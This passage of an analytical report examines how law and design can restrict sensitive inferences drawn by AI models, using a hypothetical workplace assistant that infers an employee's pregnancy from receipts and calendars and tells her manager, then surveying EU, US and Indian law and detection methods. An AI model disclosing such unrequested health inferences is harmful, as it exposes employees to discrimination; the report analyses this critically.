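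American nuclear law classifies information by subject, without the list of combinations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. This information counts as secret from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it down and without an official having to decide, which is why people call it "born secret". In the mid-1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far public knowledge would go by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from open literature. They produced a credible design, and the laboratory kept it secret even though they had used no secret documents.

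How far this doctrine reaches outside the government is unsettled. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance. Morland said that the article was based on public sources and interviews. The government argued that it still contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge stopped publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine binds a private citizen who has worked out a secret. By suing, the government had meanwhile suggested that Morland was roughly right. The Department of Energy tells its staff not to comment when classified information appears in public, to avoid confirming it in this way.

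A born-secret rule for pregnancy would restrict the fact however the assistant learned it. The advantage is that nobody would need to reconstruct which receipts and appointments the assistant combined. But the rule would stop the assistant from repeating what Joan herself has told her manager, or from working out her maternity pay. Under nuclear law, officials deal with this problem by declassifying information. At work, the restriction would end only for the people Joan has told, so the rule would depend as much on who is telling whom as on the fact itself.

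### The norms of the setting

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that no fact is sensitive in itself. Under her theory, contextual integrity, the legitimate norms of the setting determine whether a fact may pass from one person to another. For example, a midwife may know that Joan is pregnant. By contrast, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as an invasion of privacy when co-workers learn an employee's medical history. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls the theory perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars of law and computing.

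Nissenbaum compares a new practice with the one it replaces by asking who passes what information to whom, about whom and on what condition. A street camera changes a condition, because people in the street used to be able to see who was watching them. This answers the camera's defenders, who say that anyone could see those people anyway. Before the assistant, a clerk in accounts saw Joan's taxi fares and paid them, while her manager saw her leave requests and approved them. The assistant treats fares submitted for payment as evidence about her health, and passes that on to a manager who never handled the receipts. The type of information, the recipient and the condition have all changed, so what the assistant said is wrong under Nissenbaum's theory. This holds even if nobody has listed pregnancy as a sensitive subject, and a remark about Martin's job application would be wrong for much the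 same reasons.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) claims that contextual integrity leaves out information that someone infers from other data. This overstates a limit that Nissenbaum acknowledges. She compares data to a food chain, in which people derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones, and asks whether norms for the lower-order facts are enough to govern the higher-order ones. She says the theory can answer this, but the harder case is what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates, which have no meaning that a norm could attach to. Joan's receipts and appointments do have a meaning, but if the assistant had worked from her typing rhythm instead, there would be no norm to compare it with.

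*What's Privacy Good for?* argues more convincingly that if posting photos online is normal because everyone does it, a theory built on norms may find nothing wrong when new software exploits those photos. The same could happen at work once most employers run such assistants. Nissenbaum's definition requires norms to be legitimate, so a critic can reject an established practice that damages people's interests or the purpose of the setting. But Nissenbaum concedes that purposes are often the most contentious part of a setting, and a company and its staff may well disagree about whether managing people includes predicting their absences.

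The theory is hard to turn into something a machine can apply because norms, by Nissenbaum's account, may be unwritten or approximate, and may vary between cultures or be known only locally. An assistant that reads a chat between Joan and a manager who is also her friend would first have to decide which setting they are in. Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum put part of the theory into formal logic in 2006. In their system, every message has a sender, a recipient, a subject and a type, and everyone has roles. Some norms permit messages and others limit them, and a message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one permitting norm and every limiting norm. They also included rules for what a person can work out from information they already have, such as a postcode from a full address.

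That logic can express "managers may not learn of a pregnancy unless the employee has told them". It works best where somebody has already written the norms down, as in American rules on medical and financial records. For an assistant, its weak spot is the rules about what a person can compute. Someone must write each of these rules in advance, which would take much the same expertise as writing a classification guide. The rules also describe deductions that are certain, whereas the evidence about Joan makes a pregnancy only probable.

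### What people can foresee

Norms are connected with expectations, but *Beyond PII* contains evidence that people's expectations are too poor to support a simpler test that restricts any conclusion the person would not have expected. Its researchers surveyed 240 adults in the United States in summer 2025. Each participant read four short texts from a set of 32 synthetic online comments. A language model could infer one of eight attributes from each text, among them age, occupation, location and relationship status. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. One text said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around" since the writer turned 30, and the hidden attribute was the writer's occupation, taxi driver.

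On average, participants spotted 48% of the inferable attributes. Guessing would give 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as correct. Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Of the 240 participants, 8% found all four of their attributes and 14% found none. Guessing would give about 3% and 13%, so a minority seem to have some skill and the rest seem to have very little.

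Even the 48% may overstate how well participants did, because it ignores false alarms. Someone who rated everything "very likely" would score 100%. On a second score, which gives equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the seven wrong ones, participants averaged 0.58. The researchers compare this with 0.40 for random guessing, but a participant who gave all eight attributes the same confident rating would get 0.50, so the margin is small. People who used language models daily did no better than those who rarely used them.

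Participants then learned what the model could infer and tried to rewrite the text to prevent it while keeping its meaning. They succeeded in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same simple instructions, succeeded in 50%, and Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, in 24% or 12% depending on its setting. Most participants paraphrased, which tends to leave the clue in place. For example, one who had to hide a taxi driver's occupation replaced driving with giving people rides. Making the text vaguer worked more often, but this comparison covers 124 selected rewrites, only about 14 of which used deliberate ambiguity.

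The texts were invented and were not the participants' own, and people might be better at spotting what their own writing gives away. But participants also knew that something could be inferred, which should have made them more alert than in ordinary life. On balance, the result probably applies to Joan, who would have had to connect a taxi fare, a cancellation fee and a question about holiday. Someone who never considered a conclusion has no expectation about it, so a policy would have to be based on whether she would have objected had she known. The survey offers little help with that question. Of the participants, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four of their attributes and 28% about none. Concern hardly differed between attributes, but the eight attributes in the survey did not include health, religion or sexual orientation.

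### A duty to justify

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose to put the burden on whoever draws the conclusion. Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences made by algorithms. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or if it is hard to verify, as predictions and opinions are, and someone uses it for an important decision. Before drawing such inferences an organisation would have to explain three things:

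1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person concerned could afterwards challenge an inference as unreasonable.

Joan's employer would find it hard to justify predicting pregnancies. It could perhaps defend using calendars for planning, but it would struggle to defend using taxi receipts. A coming absence is relevant to who should lead a project in March, but it is not acceptable to hold a pregnancy against someone when choosing. To show that its predictions are reliable, the company would have to measure how often they are right, which would require records of who was pregnant, including those who never said so. A forecast of availability based on approved leave would be much easier to justify.

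The duty also covers conclusions that the other approaches tend to miss. If the assistant writes that Joan lacks commitment, it names no protected attribute or secret link, and Rumbold and Wilson's duty to respect privacy does not cover judgements of character. But the company would still have to justify the remark, because it is an opinion that nobody can verify and Joan could lose the project over it.

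Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss several objections to the right. Explaining why a method is reliable may expose trade secrets or intellectual property. The right would also have to be balanced against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, both of which European law protects. The European Court of Justice has taken a narrower view of data protection law's purpose, holding that it governs the data that go into an assessment and is not meant to guarantee an accurate result. The objection from free expression is much weaker when the duty falls only on organisations that use algorithms for important decisions, though it would be serious if people had to justify their opinions of one another.

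Another worry is that companies would be judging themselves. Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, compares laws that rely on such self-assessment to asking the fox about the danger to the hens. Requiring companies to submit their assessments to a regulator would make the companies more accountable, but they might then write the assessments as publicity instead of candidly. Timing is also difficult, because a review before launch is close to a licensing system and a review afterwards may come too late to prevent harm.

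For an assistant built on a language model, perhaps the largest obstacle is having to justify an inference before making it. Target could have written a justification when it decided to build its pregnancy score, but Joan's employer never decided to predict pregnancies. Solove quotes Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who argue for much the same reason that the risks of general-purpose AI are nearly impossible to assess meaningfully. The employer could justify the assistant's tasks in advance, but not every conclusion the assistant may reach while carrying them out. It would still have to say which inferences "invade privacy", probably by going back to a list or to the norms of the setting.

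### Where to put the threshold

Each of these definitions also needs a confidence threshold. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out how arbitrary that threshold can be. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of belonging to a category, they are included at a threshold of 79% but excluded at 81%. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also admit that they cannot say what level of accuracy is high enough.

Some simple arithmetic narrows the choice a little. Let *p* be the probability that the conclusion is true, *T* the harm of stating it if it is true, and *F* the harm of stating it if it is false. The expected harm is

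*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose that telling Joan's manager she is pregnant does 10 units of harm if it is true and none if it is false. The expected harm is then 2 when the assistant is 20% sure and 9.7 when it is 97% sure, so it makes sense to restrict only confident conclusions. Now suppose that a false statement does 6 units of harm, because she loses the project anyway. The expected harm is 6.8 at 20% and about 9.9 at 97%, an increase of less than half, so a high threshold would let through statements nearly as harmful as the ones it stops. In practice the difference is somewhat larger, because a manager will take a 97% estimate more seriously than a 20% one. Still, a threshold becomes less useful as the harm from a false conclusion grows.

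Starting probabilities also differ between people. A threshold of 10% suits a workforce in which 3% are pregnant, but if the figure were 12% among women in their early thirties, the assistant would exceed the threshold for all of them before reading any records. The company could instead restrict any conclusion whose odds have at least tripled because of the evidence. That would restrict estimates of about 9% or more for someone who started at 3%, and about 29% or more for someone who started at 12%. But it would also allow the assistant to remark that any woman in her early thirties has a 12% chance of being pregnant, a generalisation of the sort employers have long used against women. A rule based on change therefore needs a separate ban on acting on the group's average.

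### Conclusions that are false

Privacy rules often refer to disclosing or revealing a fact, but strictly speaking, only something true can be revealed. The order on classification also uses "reveals", which is reasonable for military secrets, because a wrong guess about Heron may do no damage and might even help. A false conclusion about a person, however, can still harm them. If Joan's hospital visits were for a thyroid complaint, the assistant's statement would disclose no pregnancy, but she would still lose the project. The company can cover such cases by restricting any output that "states or implies" a pregnancy, whether or not it is true.

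False conclusions also undermine the right to challenge. To correct the record, Joan would have to explain why she goes to the hospital, and so tell her manager about the thyroid complaint. She might reasonably prefer to leave the error uncorrected. She could avoid this disclosure if she were allowed to object to the use of her receipts without saying what they were for.

Errors are more likely when a system reaches its conclusion through several guesses. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this proxy hopping and describe a study in which researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred an emotion from the movement. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time. Suppose an assistant guesses from taxi fares that Joan attends a clinic, from the clinic that she is pregnant, and from the pregnancy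 that she will not want a demanding project. The third guess is a stereotype, and no list of health conditions would cover it if the assistant left the first two out of its answer.

### Conclusions nobody has thought of

In an October 2026 essay, Solove warns that AI can find patterns people do not see, so organisations that do not know what a system can infer are "flying blind". An attribute list still works if the new conclusion falls under an existing heading, as when someone finds a new way to detect an illness. A list of links does not work here at all, because its writers can include only the combinations they know. Norms give some guidance by analogy. The duty to justify works best in principle, since it covers every high-risk inference, but an organisation cannot justify a conclusion in advance if it does not know its system will draw it.

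An alternative is to list the conclusions the assistant may draw about a person, instead of those it may not. For staffing, the list might include their skills, their current workload, the leave they have booked and whether a claim is within the rules. The assistant would withhold anything else it worked out about a named employee, including conclusions that nobody had foreseen. Such a list is feasible for an assistant with a few fixed tasks, but hardly feasible for one that answers any question an employee thinks of.

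It has a drawback even where it is feasible. If the assistant used only the leave Joan had booked, which in October included none for the spring, it would report that she was free in March. Her manager might then give her a project that she would have to hand over within weeks.

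## Laws that restrict inferences

Several laws already restrict inferences, though none is as specific as the example rule for Joan's employer. How much they would help Joan depends on where she lives. The European Union bans AI systems that infer certain facts about people, and its highest court has extended data protection law to facts that someone could deduce. Colorado requires consent for some inferences, and California gives people a right to see the inferences a business keeps about them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has brought cases over inferences from location data.

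### Three bans in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems and prohibits a few practices in Article 5. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Three of them restrict inferences about emotions, about traits such as race, and about future crimes.

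The EU AI Act, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, forbids selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the power that employers and schools hold over people, and doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The ban therefore applies whether or not the inference is correct.

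The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice or typing rhythm. A system may note that an employee is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists examples outside the ban, including inferring emotions from written text and detecting pain or fatigue. A call centre may also use voice to track its customers' emotions, but not its employees'. The guidelines read the medical exception narrowly, so an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring staff for stress or burnout.

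The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which leaves a large gap for language models. An assistant could read an employee's messages and tell her manager that she seems anxious without breaking the ban, while a system that drew the same conclusion from video of her face, probably on weaker evidence, would break it.

Article 5 also forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police work. Under the guidelines, a political party could not use a system that infers people's politics from their photos, but a developer could label photos by ethnic group to check that a training set represents everyone. Health is not on the list, so this ban would not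 cover a system that infers pregnancy from the way someone walks.

The crime ban forbids predicting that a person will commit an offence based solely on a profile or personality traits. The preamble's examples include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts (Taylor Wessing, 2023). An assistant that checks expense claims could therefore report an altered receipt. A list of employees likely to commit fraud, based on their debts and family size, would be a borderline case, because the guidelines exclude some profiling by private companies in which any prediction of crime is incidental.

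All three bans apply to selling or using a system to draw the conclusion, so an authority does not have to prove that anyone stated the conclusion or acted on it. This partly avoids the difficulty of observing what a model has inferred, and it works well for a product sold as an emotion detector. A general assistant has no such purpose, but a manager who asked it which staff looked unhappy in a recorded meeting would be using it to infer emotions. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the assistant produces the remark without being asked. National authorities enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

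The EU amended the Act in 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its final approval on 29 June. The amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems and prohibit sexual deepfakes. The new prohibition, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, starts on 2 December 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited AI practices and compliance guide 2026*. It restricts what a system may generate and does not change the three bans on inference. The postponement matters more for Joan, because the Act classes tools that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. Without it, her employer's assistant might have had to meet requirements on testing, records and human oversight sooner.

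### Deduced facts under the GDPR

None of the Article 5 bans covers inferring a pregnancy from receipts. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes much closer to doing so. It prohibits processing "special category" data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Processing includes consulting, combining, storing, using and disclosing data, so the prohibition can apply at every stage from forming a conclusion to acting on it. The text covers data "revealing" some of these traits and data "concerning" others, which left open whether it also covers data from which a trait has to be inferred.

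In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the EU Court of Justice held that "revealing" in Article 9 of the GDPR includes revealing indirectly, through a mental operation such as comparison or deduction. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. One head who had not filed a declaration challenged the commission's decision against him. The Lithuanian court asked whether Article 9 allowed a law to require publication of data from which readers could determine someone's political views, union membership or sexual orientation. The declarations named spouses, and a spouse's name can indicate sexual orientation. The Court also declined to apply a narrower test to health data merely because Article 9 describes it as data "concerning" health.

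The deduction in that case took one step and was close to certain, but later rulings dealt with less certain ones. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. The prohibition would therefore cover a false guess about Joan, or a guess that nobody asked for.

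*Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes two rulings of 4 October 2024. In one, *Lindenapotheke*, the court held that orders placed with an online pharmacy are health data even without a diagnosis. The medicines needed no prescription and customers might have been buying them for someone else, but the court held that a certain degree of probability was enough. It did not quantify that probability, so the ruling does not settle whether an estimate from only one of Joan's three sources would count.

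The other ruling concerned the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. A man had mentioned his sexual orientation in a public panel discussion, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to collect and analyse other data about his orientation for advertising. By the same reasoning, an employee's online announcement of her pregnancy would not entitle her employer to look for further evidence of it in her calendar.

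In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden, Germany, applied the pharmacy ruling to payment records and found that the contents of a shopping basket may be sensitive. The lotion and cotton balls that Target used to calculate its pregnancy scores would be an obvious example.

If Joan worked in the EU, her employer would probably have broken Article 9 when the assistant combined her records into a statement about a pregnancy. The exception for employment law covers what an employer must do by law, such as arranging maternity pay, and that does not require a guess about who should lead a project. Explicit consent is another exception, but an employee is hardly free to refuse her employer. National data protection authorities enforce the article, and Rijo puts the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In a recent case in Norway, which applies the GDPR but is not in the EU, the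 advertising company Xandr is to pay the largest data protection fine in the country's history, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Dachwitz, 2026). Xandr had passed data on users of the gay dating app Grindr to many other advertising firms, and such data can reveal their sexual orientation.

### If everything is sensitive

The rulings fall on the broad side of the dilemma Solove described, where nearly all data become sensitive. The accounts department would then need an Article 9 exception to repay Joan's taxi fare. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* calls the line between ordinary and sensitive data a key challenge for businesses. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, deleting the obviously sensitive fields may not be enough. A company must also check that its software doesn't use proxies or inferences, which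 is particularly hard with machine learning.

The objection is strong against the wording of the rulings but weaker against their effects so far. The cases above concern publication, advertising and sales, and in most of them the sensitive fact was easy to infer from the data. Paying a taxi fare involves no such inference. But an accountant can't rely on the wording for protection, because the 2023 ruling made the company's intentions irrelevant. In practice, regulators have to choose which of the many possible breaches to pursue.

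A judgment in July 2026 suggests that the category has limits. The CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026) describes how four athletes challenged Austria's anti-doping agency for publishing their names, their bans and the reasons for the bans online. A banned substance can hint at an illness, because the anti-doping code allows some substances for medical treatment. The court still decided that doping data are not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). That makes it harder to argue that any conceivable inference about health is enough to bring data into the category.

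Britain kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised a narrower reading. Under its guidance, a reasonably certain inference makes data sensitive, but an educated guess does so only if an organisation uses it to treat someone differently. By that test, the accounts department could pay the fare without an exception, but the assistant would need one because it used the fare to recommend someone else.

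### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission came close to resolving the problem by removing protection from inferences. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. A leaked draft, quoted by PYMNTS, limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. It expressly excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". The phrase closely follows the reasoning in the Lithuanian case, which the draft would have reversed.

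The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave an example of the leaked draft's likely effect. A courier company tracks its employees' work phones, notices regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers a health condition. Under the draft, the inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it on record for decisions about promotion and tasks. The institute also mentioned shopping habits that indicate a pregnancy the shopper may not yet know about.

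The Commission dropped the limit before publishing its proposal, as IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reported. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved", according to Newman's (2025) *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal instead adds exceptions to Article 9, including one for developing and operating AI. A note from the Council of the EU explains that this exception covers sensitive data that a company does not aim to process but that remain in its systems. Under the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, a company that relies on the exception must take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it identifies. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for example because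 developers would have to rebuild a model that has memorised the data, the company must prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or from reaching third parties.

That last condition is close to an inference policy, since the company may keep the information but must control what the system does with it. The draft is less clear about an assistant like the one at Joan's company. The exception covers operating AI, and her employer was not trying to process data on pregnancies. But the duty to remove or protect data applies to what the company "identifies" in its training data or in the AI system, and a calendar that the assistant reads for one request may not count as part of either. A company might also argue that it never identified anything sensitive in a set of taxi fares.

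At the end of 2026 this is still a proposal, and Article 9 has not been amended. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The Council and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that.

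Campaigners object more to a separate article in the Council's text, on AI and personal data in general. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, argues in *AI* (2026) that this article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a broad coalition appealed to legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification. noyb's reading is a campaigner's, and the text does preserve a right to object, but people can hardly object to an inference they do not know about.

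### Colorado's 24-hour rule

Colorado avoids much of the dilemma by tying the restriction to how companies use data. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences that a company makes from personal data, alone or combined with other data, and uses to indicate a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition or diagnosis, sex life or sexual orientation, or citizenship. In one of the rules' examples, location data are not sensitive in general, but they become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone visited a reproductive health clinic, and from that a health condition.

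A company needs consent to process a sensitive inference. For people over thirteen, Rule 6.10 makes an exception if the company meets four conditions:

1. A reasonable consumer would find the purpose obvious from the context and from their relationship with the company.
2. The company permanently deletes the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first.
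3. The company does not transfer, sell or share the inference with any contractor that processes data for it, any affiliate or any third party.
4. The company uses the personal data and the inference only for the purpose it disclosed to the consumer.

A draft of the rule allowed only 12 hours. The company must also describe these inferences and their deletion in its privacy notice, and record in its risk assessment how it deletes them and verifies the deletion.

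Suppose a customer asks a chemist's chatbot which painkillers she can take with a folic acid supplement. The chatbot infers that she may be pregnant and warns her about ibuprofen. The purpose of the inference is obvious, and the company could delete it that evening. The company would not be allowed to use the inference to send her coupons for cots. Target's scheme would have met none of these conditions, because shoppers did not expect the score and the company needed it for months.

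The ban on sharing may be the hardest condition for a company using a language model to meet. Many companies use models that run on a provider's servers, and a provider that handles data on a company's behalf is a processor under Colorado law. If the chemist's chatbot runs on such a service, the provider receives the conversation and generates the inference, so the chemist has arguably shared the inference as soon as it is made. A company that runs its own model avoids this problem. Deleting the inference is also complicated, because copies may remain in a chat history, a log and a backup.

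The attorney general and district attorneys enforce the Colorado Privacy Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and consumers cannot sue under it. Joan could not rely on it because it does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants. She would need the law against pregnancy discrimination, which restricts how an employer acts on a pregnancy but does not stop it from guessing that someone is pregnant.

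### A right to see the inference in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers employees, but it mostly deals with inferences a business has already drawn. It counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes, abilities or similar traits. People can ask a large enough business to show them the personal information it holds about them.

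Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said in a March 2022 opinion that this right extends to inferences a business generated internally, even from public records. The business may withhold the formula behind an inference if the formula is a trade secret, but must normally disclose the inference itself. An inference not used to build a profile falls outside the definition. For example, a shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel does not have to report it as an inference.

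If the assistant at Joan's company saved the note "Joan: pregnant, due April", Joan could probably demand to see it, but she would have to think to ask. She could then ask the company to correct it if it was wrong, though that might mean explaining her hospital visits. It is less clear that she could have it deleted, because the right to deletion covers information a business collected from the consumer, and the company arguably produced this note itself. If the assistant told her manager and saved nothing, there may be no inference to disclose.

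Another provision lets Californians limit how businesses use sensitive information, such as health data, but only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about the person. This is close to Munch's view that the wrong lies in the inquiry, and it has the same weakness in Joan's case, because her manager only asked about a project.

Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer, among other things, a worker's health, reliability or performance from systematic observation. This is a modest version of the duty to justify that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. It is uncertain whether routine reading of calendars and receipts counts as systematic observation. The attorney general and a specialised privacy agency enforce the law, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional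 ones, before adjustment for inflation.

### The FTC and location data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC has relied on its power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In December 2024 the FTC accused Gravy Analytics, a company that traded in location data from phones, of selling sensitive characteristics it had inferred from people's movements, including health decisions, political activities and religious views. The complaint charged the sale of these inferences separately from the sale of the location records.

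On the same day, the FTC announced a case against another data broker, Mobilewalla. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla drew virtual boundaries around pregnancy centres and maternity clinics and used the phones it detected there to build an audience of pregnant women for advertisers. This is the same kind of evidence as Joan's taxi fares, though it also includes the phones of midwives and visiting relatives.

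Both companies settled. The orders restrict their use and sale of data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, churches and union offices. Gravy Analytics also had to delete its historic location data and the products it built from them, unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous. So the FTC addressed a charge about what the companies concluded from data largely by limiting the data itself. That remedy is practical for a company whose whole business is location records, but it would not work for an employer that needs its calendars.

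Andrew Ferguson, one of the commissioners, supported the charges over location data sold without proper consent but dissented on the inferences. He argued that the law does not restrict how a company analyses lawfully acquired data or what it infers from them. His view is nearly the Inference Principle that Mainz defends. Ferguson became chairman of the FTC the following month. Because the companies settled, no court ruled on whether selling an inference is unfair in itself, and the charge remains a weak precedent.

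### An untested argument in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no provision on inferences and no list of sensitive data. It does limit a person's consent to a specified purpose and the personal data necessary for it. In one of the Act's illustrations, a woman lets a telemedicine app read her phone contacts, but her consent does not cover them because the app does not need them to provide medical advice.

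*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies purpose limitation to conclusions. It divides an AI agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. On this view, permission to read a calendar does not include permission to draw every conclusion its entries support. An agent that infers a protected trait without being asked would breach purpose limitation, because nobody specified that inference as a purpose and the task did not need it.

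For Joan, the argument depends on what the task needed. Her employer could reply that a coming absence is directly relevant to who should lead a project in March, so the inference served the purpose of staffing. The Act also permits some processing for employment purposes without consent, and this exception may cover staffing entirely. Because the Act lists no sensitive traits, a court would have to take the idea of a protected trait from elsewhere, such as constitutional or discrimination law. The argument is untested, and the Act's main duties begin only in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

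### The laws compared

None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for confidence, and only Colorado's gives inferences an expiry date. The last column of the table is for a case in which Joan works in the law's jurisdiction and the assistant tells her manager she is probably pregnant.

| Law | Stage it governs | Consequence | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forming the conclusion, through a system sold or used for that purpose | Ban, with fines | Outside all three bans |
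| GDPR, Article 9 | Forming, keeping, stating and acting | Ban unless an exception applies, with fines | Probably a breach |
| Colorado Privacy Act Rules | Forming, keeping, stating and acting | Consent, or deletion within 24 hours and no sharing | Outside the law, which excludes employees |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Mainly keeping, with a risk assessment before some inferences about workers | Disclosure to the person on request | A right to see any note that forms part of a profile |
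| FTC Act, unfair practices | Selling inferences and using them to target people | Orders to stop and to delete data | Probably outside, since the cases concern data brokers |
| India's data protection act, on the 2026 argument | Forming the conclusion | Breach of purpose limitation, with a financial penalty | Untested |

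## Detecting that a sensitive conclusion has been drawn

To enforce any of these laws, or a rule of its own, Joan's employer first has to notice that the assistant has drawn a forbidden conclusion. The employer's ordinary security logs would show nothing wrong in October, because the assistant had permission to read every record it used.

In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Krti Tallam states the problem formally. An assistant may read the sources *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ, and it combines them by some process of synthesis, *f*, into a result:

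*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ) = *r*

Is the person who asked permitted to receive *r*? In Joan's case, the sources are her calendar, expense claims and leave requests, and *r* is the advice to choose a colleague over her because she is probably pregnant.

### Why a neural network is harder to check than a database

In a database, *f* is a query someone has written down, and the database can work out exactly which rows contributed to each line of the output. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) uses a notation in which × joins rows from different tables and + merges the results. A line with the history *a*₁ × *b*₁ + *a*₁ × *b*₂ came from one row of the first table, matched with two rows of the second. The paper's system, FlowGuard, lets administrators write rules about these histories and adds the checks to each query. One rule drops any line of a public report that is based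 on data from fewer than three people. With a similar rule, Joan's company could keep a team of two out of a report on half-days off. In early tests, the checks added almost nothing to the running time of most queries.

Language models provide no such history. Tallam gives three reasons why the question is harder for AI agents. Nobody has specified what the neural network does with its input. An agent may also discover new sources as it works, so they can't all be listed in advance. And the person asking may not know which sources contributed. Joan's case is harder still because the model's general knowledge about pregnancy comes from its training and is not in any of the sources.

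A database has this advantage only in tracing where a result came from. The company cannot tell from a complete list of contributing rows what a manager could infer from the line those rows produced.

Tallam's worked example is due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before buying a company. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the valuation. A coordinating agent splits this into searches of the financial records, the legal annexes and a review committee's memo. A second agent fetches documents, and a third writes the summary. The second agent may open the deal room but not the committee's workspace, where the memo describes a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if something happens, such as a lost lawsuit. Each step needs its own decision. The coordinator may be allowed to delegate the search of the annexes but not of the memo. The second agent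 may be allowed to read two collections but not to combine them. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but not to one presented as complete when an important source is missing.

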